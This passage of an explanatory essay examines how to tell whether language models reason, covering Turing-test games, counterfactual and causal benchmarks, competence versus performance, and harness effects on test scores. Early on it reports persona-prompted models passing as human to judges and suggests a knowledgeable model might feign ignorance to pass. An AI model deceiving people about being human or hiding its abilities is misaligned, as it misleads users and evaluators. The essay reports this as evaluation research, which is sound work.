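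In some games, the model received only a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human, along with background information. In others, the instructions also gave it a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen report how often judges chose the machine as the human:

| System | With the persona | Without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
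| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human to judges more often than the actual humans did. The persona gave the model instructions on how to present itself, without any new training, and raised its success rate from 36% to 73%. The increase therefore mostly reflects how human the model sounded, and is poor evidence that it reasoned better.

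The comparison with ELIZA supports this reading. Without the persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, although both could answer many questions that ELIZA could only redirect to the person asking. Ranking the systems by these results would therefore be of very little use in deciding which one to trust with a logic problem.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a decision concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine, perhaps because its training text contains so many descriptions of such experiences. Some judges correctly identified the human because the human didn't know something, so a model with wide knowledge may have to pretend to be ignorant to pass.

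Even with longer conversations of 15 minutes in a later experiment, judges chose the newer GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Turing's test could also be used to examine reasoning, since a judge can ask about almost anything. A judge who spent the 15 minutes setting new problems and checking the answers would learn much more about reasoning, but might identify the machine because it solved them too quickly.

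### Correct answers to new problems

The chess player who copied moves would have none to copy if one of the grandmasters left. Similarly, a new problem can leave a language model with no earlier answer to copy. Suppose a system that can reason about a certain kind of problem has a 50% chance of solving a new one, while a system without that ability has a 1% chance of guessing the answer. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to 98%.

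This calculation holds only if the problem is new. If the answer was already on the web, a system without the ability might have a 45% chance of reproducing it. The ratio would then fall to about 1.1, and the correct answer would be no more informative than the "if it had rained" construction. Mahowald and colleagues warn that including test questions in the training text can greatly inflate a model's score.

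A model can also use a shortcut to answer new questions. Bender and Koller discuss BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence followed from another. It relied partly on how many words the sentences shared. This often works, but "The lion that the man feared killed a goat" contains every word of "The man killed a goat", and the second sentence does not follow from the first. On problems designed to defeat this shortcut, BERT's performance fell significantly below chance. BERT also did well on a test of arguments, but its performance fell to chance when researchers added versions with a negation.

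Varied problems test reasoning better than similar ones because a shortcut that works for one kind of problem is likely to fail for another. Ten correct answers to nearly identical questions may all come from the same shortcut. A tester can change the numbers, the wording and the irrelevant details, and include problems where the obvious answer is wrong.

Language models now answer many checkable questions correctly. Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, says AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. Better grammar is unlikely to explain this, because Mahowald and colleagues found that models as early as GPT-2 wrote grammatical English, and that grammatical skill seems to have leveled off since.

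Memorization or training on similar problems might explain some of these successes, but a series of correct answers to new and varied problems is much better evidence of reasoning than anything in a model's prose. This evidence applies only to those kinds of problems, though, so a model that excels at mathematics could still make mistakes about a garden.

To test whether a language model can reason about a story, we have to ask it questions and vary the details. Suppose seedlings die in a drought, but slugs would have eaten them whatever the weather. If asked what would have happened with rain, the model should say the seedlings would still have died. If the story has no slugs, it should say they would have lived. Giving both answers is better evidence of reasoning than writing an elegant paragraph about how the plants would have grown in both cases.

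## Can language models reason counterfactually?

The story about seedlings and slugs gives a model every fact it needs. Many counterfactual questions depend on something nobody has stated, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl divides the work of answering them into three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances from what actually happened.
2. Intervention: change the condition.
3. Prediction: work out the new result, keeping the hidden circumstances the same.

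Suppose a plant's growth in centimeters, y, depends on how many centimeters of rain it gets, x, and on everything else about its place in the garden, u:

y = x + u

Some places are better than others, but u averages 0 over the whole garden. One plant got 2 cm of rain and grew 5 cm. To work out how much it would have grown with 4 cm of rain, the gardener first finds u from what happened. Since 5 = 2 + u, u must be 3, so the plant was in an unusually good place. It would have been in the same place in a wetter summer, so it would have grown 4 + 3 = 7 cm.

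A system that skips abduction and uses the average value of u answers 4 cm. That is a sensible prediction for a random plant but absurd for this one, which grew 5 cm with less rain. Children who apply a general rule to the muddy floor and forget the second muddy child make a similar mistake. Yet "it would have grown 4 cm" is as grammatical as "it would have grown 7 cm". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), on systems that simulate how an environment changes, calls a supposed counterfactual without proper abduction "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

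Pearl calls questions about the effects of actions interventional. An example is how much a plant will grow if someone gives it 4 cm of water. If the gardener knows that u is 3, her question about last summer becomes interventional too, because she only has to put two numbers into the formula. A researcher who wants to test all three steps therefore has to leave the value of u out of the question.

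### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers who study language models also use "counterfactual" for a familiar task with altered rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 such tasks, including addition in base nine. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again.

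Wu and colleagues reported that language models failed on tasks such as arithmetic in base nine. But Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that changing the base doesn't require a model to infer anything about the past. A model that fails in base nine has failed to apply a rule it was given, which is little evidence of whether it could work out how a particular plant would have grown under different conditions.

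Changing the rules of a task can help test whether a model has learned a general method. The web contains an enormous number of sums in base ten, so a model could have memorized many of them or learned a method that works only in base ten. If it adds well in base ten but badly in base nine, its success probably depended on familiarity with base ten, though this doesn't show how well it could add in base nine with practice.

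Some counterfactual questions have no clear answer. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" Someone who answers "no" has to give up the fact that 2 × 3 = 6, and someone who answers "yes" has to give up the definition of a prime number. If a dry summer had been wet, the soil could still have been the same, but it is hard to say what would stay the same if 6 were prime.

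### Cats that eat cabbages

Early tests examined whether models followed the meaning of a counterfactual or just reacted to its vocabulary. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models the text "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities each assigned to "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. "Cabbages" is the better continuation, but a model might give it the higher probability only because "vegetarians" is nearby.

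To check this, they changed the second sentence to "In reality, families feed cats with". The right completion is now "fish", although the word "vegetarians" still appears. The table shows how often each model rated the vegetarian food more likely across more than 10,000 computer-generated examples.

| Model | "Families would feed" (vegetarian food is right) | "In reality, families feed" (vegetarian food is wrong) |
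|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71% | 28% |
| MPNet | 67% | 58% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 52% |
| BERT | 34% | 39% |

Only GPT-3 changed its preference much. MPNet looked almost as good as GPT-3 on the original sentences, so a researcher who used only those would have missed the difference.

Another experiment replaced the cats with "pets", so that the models couldn't rely on knowing what cats eat. A reader should expect that people in fact feed the pets fish after "If the pets were vegetarians", and cabbages after "Because the pets are vegetarians". GPT-3 preferred fish 48% of the time after "if" and 32% after "because", while BERT preferred it 53% after both. GPT-3 was responding to the counterfactual marker, but the word "vegetarians" still strongly influenced its choices.

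These experiments mostly test whether a model recognizes that a condition is false. None requires the model to infer a hidden circumstance. Developers have long since replaced all five models with much stronger ones.

Li and colleagues suggest repeating such tests in Chinese or another language that can leave counterfactuals unmarked. A language model would be a convenient subject because a researcher could test it in both English and Chinese without it remembering the story from the first test, as Bloom's bilingual adults may have done. The Mandarin stories would need several versions: one with only *ruguo*, one with *yaobushi*, and one that states that the condition is false. If the model made mistakes only with *ruguo*, its difficulty would be in recognizing the counterfactual. If it made mistakes in every version, the researcher would still have to test ordinary conditionals, because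 the model might have learned from much less Chinese text than English.

### A causal test with a shortcut

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung is association, or what one observation suggests about another, and the higher rungs are intervention and counterfactuals. A program chooses a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what), calculates the answer to a question about it, and puts everything into English using templates. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a model must extract the causal relations from the English, then apply causal inference to them.

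*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the questions as very difficult for the models of the time. Jin and colleagues were cautious about what the models could do, but other researchers later treated high scores on CLadder as evidence of causal reasoning.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the same program to generate 9,866 questions and tested models from several years on them. GPT-3.5 answered 56% correctly and GPT-4 71%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason before answering, reached 95% and 93%.

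They also trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many simple decision rules. It was given only superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contained phrases like "more likely". The forest answered 87% of the questions correctly.

The forest did well because the program that writes the questions leaves clues in them. Many questions give two percentages and ask whether some action will increase the chance of an outcome. A system can usually answer these by checking which percentage is larger and whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording contains a "not".

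If a system that reasons scores 94% and a system that only uses these clues scores 87%, a correct answer is very weak evidence of reasoning, with a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.87, or about 1.1. Models could also have learned the clues in training, because copies of CLadder have been on the web since 2023. When Clarke and colleagues trained four smaller models on 2,000 of the published examples, all four scores rose from between 52% and 64% to above 80%.

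Removing the background and the causal graph from CLadder questions lowered the scores of five leading models by at most about four percentage points, although the correct answer depends on that information. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models were unlikely to be using formal causal reasoning. But a model could use the graph when it has one and still do almost as well without it. Given two percentages and no graph, even a careful person would probably just compare the percentages, which usually gives the right answer in CLadder.

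The leading models also scored close to 50% on CounterBench, another set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions, where guessing gives 50%. Strangely, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, while the random forest scored 79%. The models were told to answer in one word, which may partly explain their low scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better when it could reason first.

The effect of small changes in wording is more worrying. GPT-5.2 answered one CLadder question correctly every time until the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It then got the question wrong nearly every time, even though the causal problem was the same.

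The best evidence for reasoning comes from CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, in which chance plays no part. The random forest scored 49% on these, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 94% with reasoning and 70% without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% and 72%. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.94/0.49 = 1.9, and a long run of correct answers would be strong evidence unless a single shortcut explained them all. The clues that Clarke and colleagues gave the forest can't explain this result, though the models may have learned a subtler pattern that the forest missed.

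### The price of eleven trays

Vashishtha and colleagues designed problems that require abduction. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each for an office lunch. He gets a 14% discount on the trays and pays an unstated service fee for each one. The total is $353.88, and the question is what it would have been for 11 trays.

Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 must be the fees, at $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 after the discount plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. A system that ignored the fee would answer $643.28, which looks just as reasonable.

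For comparison, the researchers wrote an interventional version of each problem that reveals the hidden amount. Nearly everything else stayed the same, including the wording of the "if instead" question.

| Model | Correct, amount revealed | Correct, amount hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75% | 61% |
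| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% |

Vashishtha and colleagues emphasize the drop, but the right-hand column is also evidence of ability. A model is unlikely to guess an answer like $648.78, so to get such answers right 82% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B must usually have done something equivalent to all three steps.

The drop could simply come from the extra arithmetic needed to find the fee, since each added step is another chance to make a mistake. If GPT-4o did the rest of the calculation equally well in both versions, it found the fee about 74% of the time. A useful control would be to ask only for the fee. A model that often got it wrong would have trouble working backward in general, even when the question isn't counterfactual.

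The researchers also wrote short computer programs with a hidden input. They told the model what each program had produced from one visible input and asked what the program could have produced from another. Several hidden values could often explain the original result, so a fully correct answer had to include every possible output.

OpenAI's o4-mini scored almost perfectly with the hidden values provided. Without them, it gave a fully correct answer to between 74% and 90% of the problems with one hidden value, depending on the type of program, and to 42% of those with three. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores ranged from 47% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 4% to 42%. Developers have released stronger models since this study, so these figures no longer reflect how well the best systems perform.

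In some of their written solutions, the models openly skipped abduction. In one, the model assumed that the hidden value was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex, which is the same mistake as assuming that the plant was in an average place. In other solutions, the models tried one hidden value after another until one fitted. These solutions received low marks for planning under the grading instructions, although trying every value is a valid, if slow, way to find the right one.

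### Fresh news and reversed changes

For the lunch problems, the researchers created new material by changing numbers and settings. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used BBC and *Guardian* news articles published after the models' training data had been collected. GPT-3.5 turbo wrote questions about causes and effects in the articles, and the paper tested LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, GPT-3.5 turbo and Claude 3 Opus on them.

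Claude 3 Opus scored 99% on COPA, an older test of cause and effect, but only 69% on the harder of two sets of single-answer questions about the news. The other models also did much worse on the news questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training data and cannot reach new causal knowledge by reasoning, as people do.

The tests differ in more than freshness. The harder news questions include false causes and effects that GPT-3.5 turbo invented to mislead the model, and some of its answers may be wrong. A better comparison would use the same method to write questions about older articles that the models had probably seen. If scores were just as low on those, the difficulty of the questions would explain the low scores. Also, picking the cause of an event from a list doesn't require working out what would have happened without it.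 Developers have released much stronger models since this test.

Chi and colleagues also argue from how language models work. A model predicts each word from the words before it, but the order of words in a sentence often differs from the order of causes and effects. For example, "The school closed because of the rain" puts the effect before the cause. This mismatch is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't rule out causal reasoning, because a system that produces one word at a time may still represent the whole situation before it produces the first word.

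Lin and colleagues developed a test called double counterfactual consistency, which works without an answer key. A model answers a question, changes the question and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and last answers should match because the question is the same. The researchers tried the test on six fairly small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, although much stronger models were already available.

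On a set of school mathematics problems, most models were correct more often than they were consistent. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized some of the answers. They also made models try again until their first and last answers matched. This improved results on mathematics problems with altered conditions, with some exceptions, but results on altered programming problems were mixed.

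Consistency is a weak test of counterfactual reasoning, though, because it doesn't check whether the counterfactual answer is correct. Suppose the prompt states that a plant grew 5 cm with 2 cm of rain. The model predicts that the plant would have grown 4 cm with 4 cm of rain, then changes the rainfall back and outputs 5 cm. It passes even though it skipped abduction. A model can also answer the counterfactual correctly but fail the test because it makes a mistake when reversing the change, as Phi-4 did in one example. And a model rewarded for consistency can learn to repeat its first answer, which Lin and colleagues observed when they trained a small model for too long.

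### What if smartphones had never caught on?

The lunch problem specifies that everything else stays unchanged. Outside such exercises, people have to decide for themselves what would have stayed the same. If smartphones had never become popular, people might still have used text messages, but it is much less clear what would have happened to taxis or newspapers.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 open-ended questions like this from websites where people discuss imaginary histories and scientific puzzles, and gave them to six recent models. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1, scored between 52 and 56. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories about what might have been often hide weak causal reasoning.

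These questions have no single correct answer, so another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the explanations. Half of the score depended on whether the explanation met a list of requirements for its question, such as staying true to the premise and covering the important mechanisms. For the other half, GPT-5.4 divided the explanation into causal links, such as "fewer people had mobile internet, so fewer companies built apps", and checked whether the text clearly expressed each one.

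The part of the score based on causal links therefore depends heavily on form. An explanation can lose points for leaving an obvious connection unstated and gain points for stating a false one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not fully assess whether the causal claims are correct. Using it is somewhat like marking a child down for saying "In the tree" instead of "The squirrel is in the tree".

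GPT-5.4 may also give higher scores to the style of GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company. A score of 65 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good historian or engineer would get from the same grader. The list of requirements is more informative, since a model that keeps relying on smartphones in a world without them has failed to apply the premise. But the overall ranking is not strong evidence about which model reasons best.

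### Familiar wording and new structures

Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to teach counterfactual reasoning to smaller models in two ways. They trained some models to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. They trained others by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and earns a reward when the final answer is correct. All the training problems used simple programs built from "if" and "else" conditions.

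The researchers then tested the models on programs of the same kind and on programs with new structures. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B found all the correct answers.

| Type of program | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 14% | 59% | 68% |
| Longer, with more conditions | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Three hidden values | 18% | 23% | 36% |
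| Loops of an unfamiliar kind | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Imitation improved the score by 45 percentage points on familiar programs but only 5 on programs with three hidden values. Reinforcement learning improved it by 54 and 18 points respectively. Tests on familiar programs alone would have made both methods look successful. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' performance on word problems like the one about the lunch, which contain no code, but imitation did not.

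The models that imitated solutions had learned to write text that looked like abduction, intervention and prediction. This often led to the right answer on familiar programs, but on harder ones the models tended to go back to assuming a value or listing possibilities. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, not solutions that merely looked right. Its benefits were limited, and 8% is a poor score, though calculation mistakes seem to have caused much of the remaining trouble. The comparison also involves only small models from one family.

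Success on a new structure is therefore better evidence of counterfactual reasoning than success on familiar wording. By this standard, o4-mini's 74% on the programs with loops is stronger evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's 93% on CLadder, even though o4-mini is a much older model. The loops were unfamiliar to the Qwen models trained on "if" and "else" programs, but o4-mini may have trained on similar puzzles. Still, the researchers generated the programs for the study, and the answers were hard to guess.

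Prediction alone can also teach a network to do abduction, at least in a very simple setting. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on sequences of numbers based on the formula

y = βx + u

This is the formula for the plant, except that the effect of each centimeter of rain, β, can vary. Each sequence contained several pairs of x and y that shared the same β, followed by a marker for one pair and a new value of x. The network had to predict the new y. To do this correctly, it had to estimate β from all the pairs and account for the chosen pair's u.

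A network doesn't have to calculate u separately. Since u equals the old y minus β times the old x, the answer is:

new y = old y + β × (new x − old x)

For the plant, β is 1, so the answer is 5 + 1 × (4 − 2) = 7. The prediction starts from what happened to this plant rather than from the average plant.

Miller and colleagues compared four types of network, and all four learned to do this for new sequences. The most accurate had the same basic design as GPT-2. When the researchers removed its attention layers, which let a network combine information from different parts of a sequence, it did no better than always predicting the average. More varied training data also improved predictions, including for sequences drawn from a different distribution.

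The success of Miller and colleagues' networks shows that learning to predict the next item in a sequence can be enough to produce a narrow kind of counterfactual reasoning. The networks were never trained on language, so they could work out what y would have been but couldn't express it in words. They were also tiny by current standards and trained specifically for this task, so their success doesn't show that a chatbot trained on web pages has learned the same method, or that it would use it when needed in conversation.

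## What does a model's failure show about its abilities?

The leading language models did no better than guessing on one set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions. They may have been unable to work out the answers, or something else about the test may have caused the errors. In Labov's study, for example, Leon's near-silence in his first interview was a poor guide to what he could do.

Psychologists who study babies constantly face this problem. Babies drop their favorite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects resting on a surface and objects floating in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should interpret machines' failures just as carefully. He uses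 Chomsky's term "competence" for any underlying ability.

In one of Firestone's examples, a program that labels pictures called a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which partly explains its strange answer. When researchers showed people such patterns with a few labels from the list, people chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.

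### What conditions suit a machine?

Suitable conditions for testing a person are fairly easy to agree on: a question in a language she knows, enough time, and a reason to try. They are much less clear for a language model. A tester can reword the question, add examples, let the model write out intermediate steps, connect it to a calculator, or train it further, and any of these may change the score.

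The linguist Roni Katzir thinks the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) discusses his argument that a model's failures show a lack of competence. A person who misreads a complicated sentence may understand it with more time. A model calculates the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so in Katzir's view more time wouldn't help it.

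A model can do more calculation on a problem if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, much as a student can use pen and paper for a sum she can't do in her head. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many multi-step problems if they have to answer at once.

Some experimental models can do the extra calculation without writing anything. One had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal calculation, its top answer was "jars". After more rounds, it was "glow sticks", which is correct. Nobody had retrained the model in between, so its first answer did not show that it could not solve the problem.

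Further training is harder to classify as a change of conditions. Many image-recognition networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". Researchers trained some networks on images in which texture was useless for identifying objects, and those networks then labeled pictures like the one of the cat by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks had been able to use shape all along, but their earlier training had never required it. This seems too generous, because training changes a network's parameters. An English speaker may speak Mandarin well after five years of lessons, but she couldn't speak it before them.

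A model's current abilities can reasonably be defined as what it can do without changes to its parameters. Rewording a question or allowing more time tests the same model under different conditions, while retraining tests what the model could learn. Examples in the prompt are a borderline case, because they leave the parameters unchanged but may teach the model something as well as clarify the task. A model with a calculator is two systems combined, and its score may be weak evidence of how well the model itself can add.

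### Measuring probabilities instead of asking

To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. The tester can instead quote the words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. To answer that question correctly, the model has to interpret it and report on its own predictions, as well as predict the right verb.

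Hu and Levy compared these methods on six models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 families, all since replaced. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave results at least as good as asking the models. The models' answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the questions became less like ordinary word prediction.

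Hu and Levy conclude that failing to answer such a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This approach may also be useful beyond grammar. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer a false-belief question in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct ending than to the wrong one.

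However, someone who asks a model for advice gets its answer, not its probabilities, so a model that has the right information but can't use it when asked is still limited in practice. Researchers also can't always measure a model's probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability that one of its models assigned to text they chose.

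### A dispute over eighty sentences

The choice of method was central to a dispute about whether language models know English grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models on 80 sentences, half of them grammatically correct. They asked the models ten times whether each sentence was correct. The models were right only 57% of the time and often changed their answers to the same question.

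All three models answered "yes" too often. One of them, davinci3, accepted 89% of the sentences and was right about 56% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. It would therefore have scored about 95% on a test containing only grammatical sentences.

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammar being tested, then checked which sentence the models rated more probable. The models chose the grammatical sentence almost every time. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, which people had judged correctly only 47% of the time in Dentella and colleagues' own experiment.

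People and models had also received slightly different instructions. People had to press C for "correct" or N for "not correct", while models could respond in any way. When Hu and colleagues gave models the same instructions as people, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants. But davinci2 and davinci3, two of the models in the original study, still scored close to chance, even though their probabilities distinguished the sentences well.

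The scoring was questionable too. Dentella and colleagues classed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the people who judged sentences of this kind accepted them. Bloom similarly counted a logically sound answer to the Bier story as an error.

Dentella and colleagues sum up their response to this criticism in part of its subtitle, "Applying different evaluation standards to humans vs. Large Language Models" (Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*). They have a point, because choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone. A person might prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied" and still find both acceptable. In another paper, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) warn that a task revealing an ability in people may not reveal the same ability in a model.

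One side measured the models' probabilities, and the other measured their answers. The probabilities contained a good deal of information about English grammar, but the oldest models could not reliably use it to answer a question. The probabilities matter more for a theory of what models learn from text, while the answers matter more to someone who wants a model to proofread a letter.

### Practice and simpler questions

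People also did better than models in an earlier study of verb agreement in nested sentences, like Chomsky's example about the man, the boy and the students. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback before the test, while the models got only the test sentences. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

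The examples may have taught the models something about nested sentences, just as practice may have taught people. The original comparison was unfair because only the people had practiced. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect scores from a model but excuse people's mistakes as slips of performance. Researchers should either excuse such mistakes in both or count them in both.

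Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Putting a sum into a story, for example, adds a demand for reading, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra demands lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, as they tend to do with younger children compared with older ones.

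They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each task had two versions. In one pair, the model either had to produce an answer or only had to rate the correct answer as more probable than the alternatives. In the other, it either answered a question about language or only assigned probabilities to words and sentences. For three of the tasks, Hu and Frank measured the "demand gap" between the versions as a difference in log odds:

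demand gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here, p₁ is the share of correct answers on the less demanding version and p₂ the share on the more demanding one. Suppose a small model scores 60% and 20%, and a large one 90% and 80%. With natural logarithms, their gaps in log-odds are about 1.8 and 0.8, so the extra demands reduce the small model's performance more.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. (The coat costs $1.50, not $3.) The Pythia family of models mostly did not show the trend. When a single model was tested at ten stages of its training, abilities showed up earlier on the simpler versions.

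Guessing could explain part of the result for analogies. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but almost never produce it unaided, so there will be a large gap between its two scores. In the grammar tests, guessing gives 50% on both versions, so those results are better evidence that extra demands can hide what small models know, though the statistical effect was fairly weak.

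All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. If Hu and Frank are right, current models, which are far more capable, should have much less trouble with a simple question about grammar. Harder tests can still require skills other than the one they are meant to measure.

### Puzzles that keep growing

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee and colleagues in June 2025, drew a broad conclusion from models' failures on puzzles. The paper compared reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, with similar models that do not. The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers waiting to cross a river.

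On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The paper concludes that the reasoning models only delay this collapse and have the same fundamental limitations as the ordinary ones.

The disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, shows why a fall to zero is hard to interpret. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the others back on top of it. If T(N) is the smallest possible number of moves,

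T(N) = 2 × T(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

The method is the same for any number of disks, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Suppose a model knows the method, makes occasional random slips and never corrects them. Its chance of writing out a perfect solution depends on how reliably it gets each move right:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution, 99.9% of moves right | Chance of a perfect solution, 99.99% of moves right |
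|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | 4% |

These reliability figures are invented, but they show that accuracy can collapse even when a model uses the same correct method throughout. Errors this rare would not explain failures on the five-disk puzzle or any other puzzle with a short solution.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgments credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the original paper's results don't support claims about fundamental limits. It attributes some of the failures to limits on how much a model can write, and points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Adding passengers to a river-crossing puzzle without enlarging the boat can make the crossing impossible, and a model shouldn't lose points for failing to solve it.

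The reply recommends checking that each puzzle has a solution and accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that lists the moves. This would avoid the length problem, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model may have memorized one. And a model that can write the program but can't carry out the steps still has a weakness that matters to anyone who relies on it for long tasks.

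A better test would show the model an arrangement of 15 disks from partway through the solution and ask for the next move. The answer is only one line long, and a model that can apply the method should usually get it right. If the model did no better over many such arrangements than choosing legal moves at random, the length of the full solution could not explain its failure.

### One model, two scores

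A more recent case shows how much test conditions can affect a leading model's score. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests for AI systems, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games.

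A model plays through a harness, which is software that sends it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it acts:

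| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Adapter raised the score much more than extra reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

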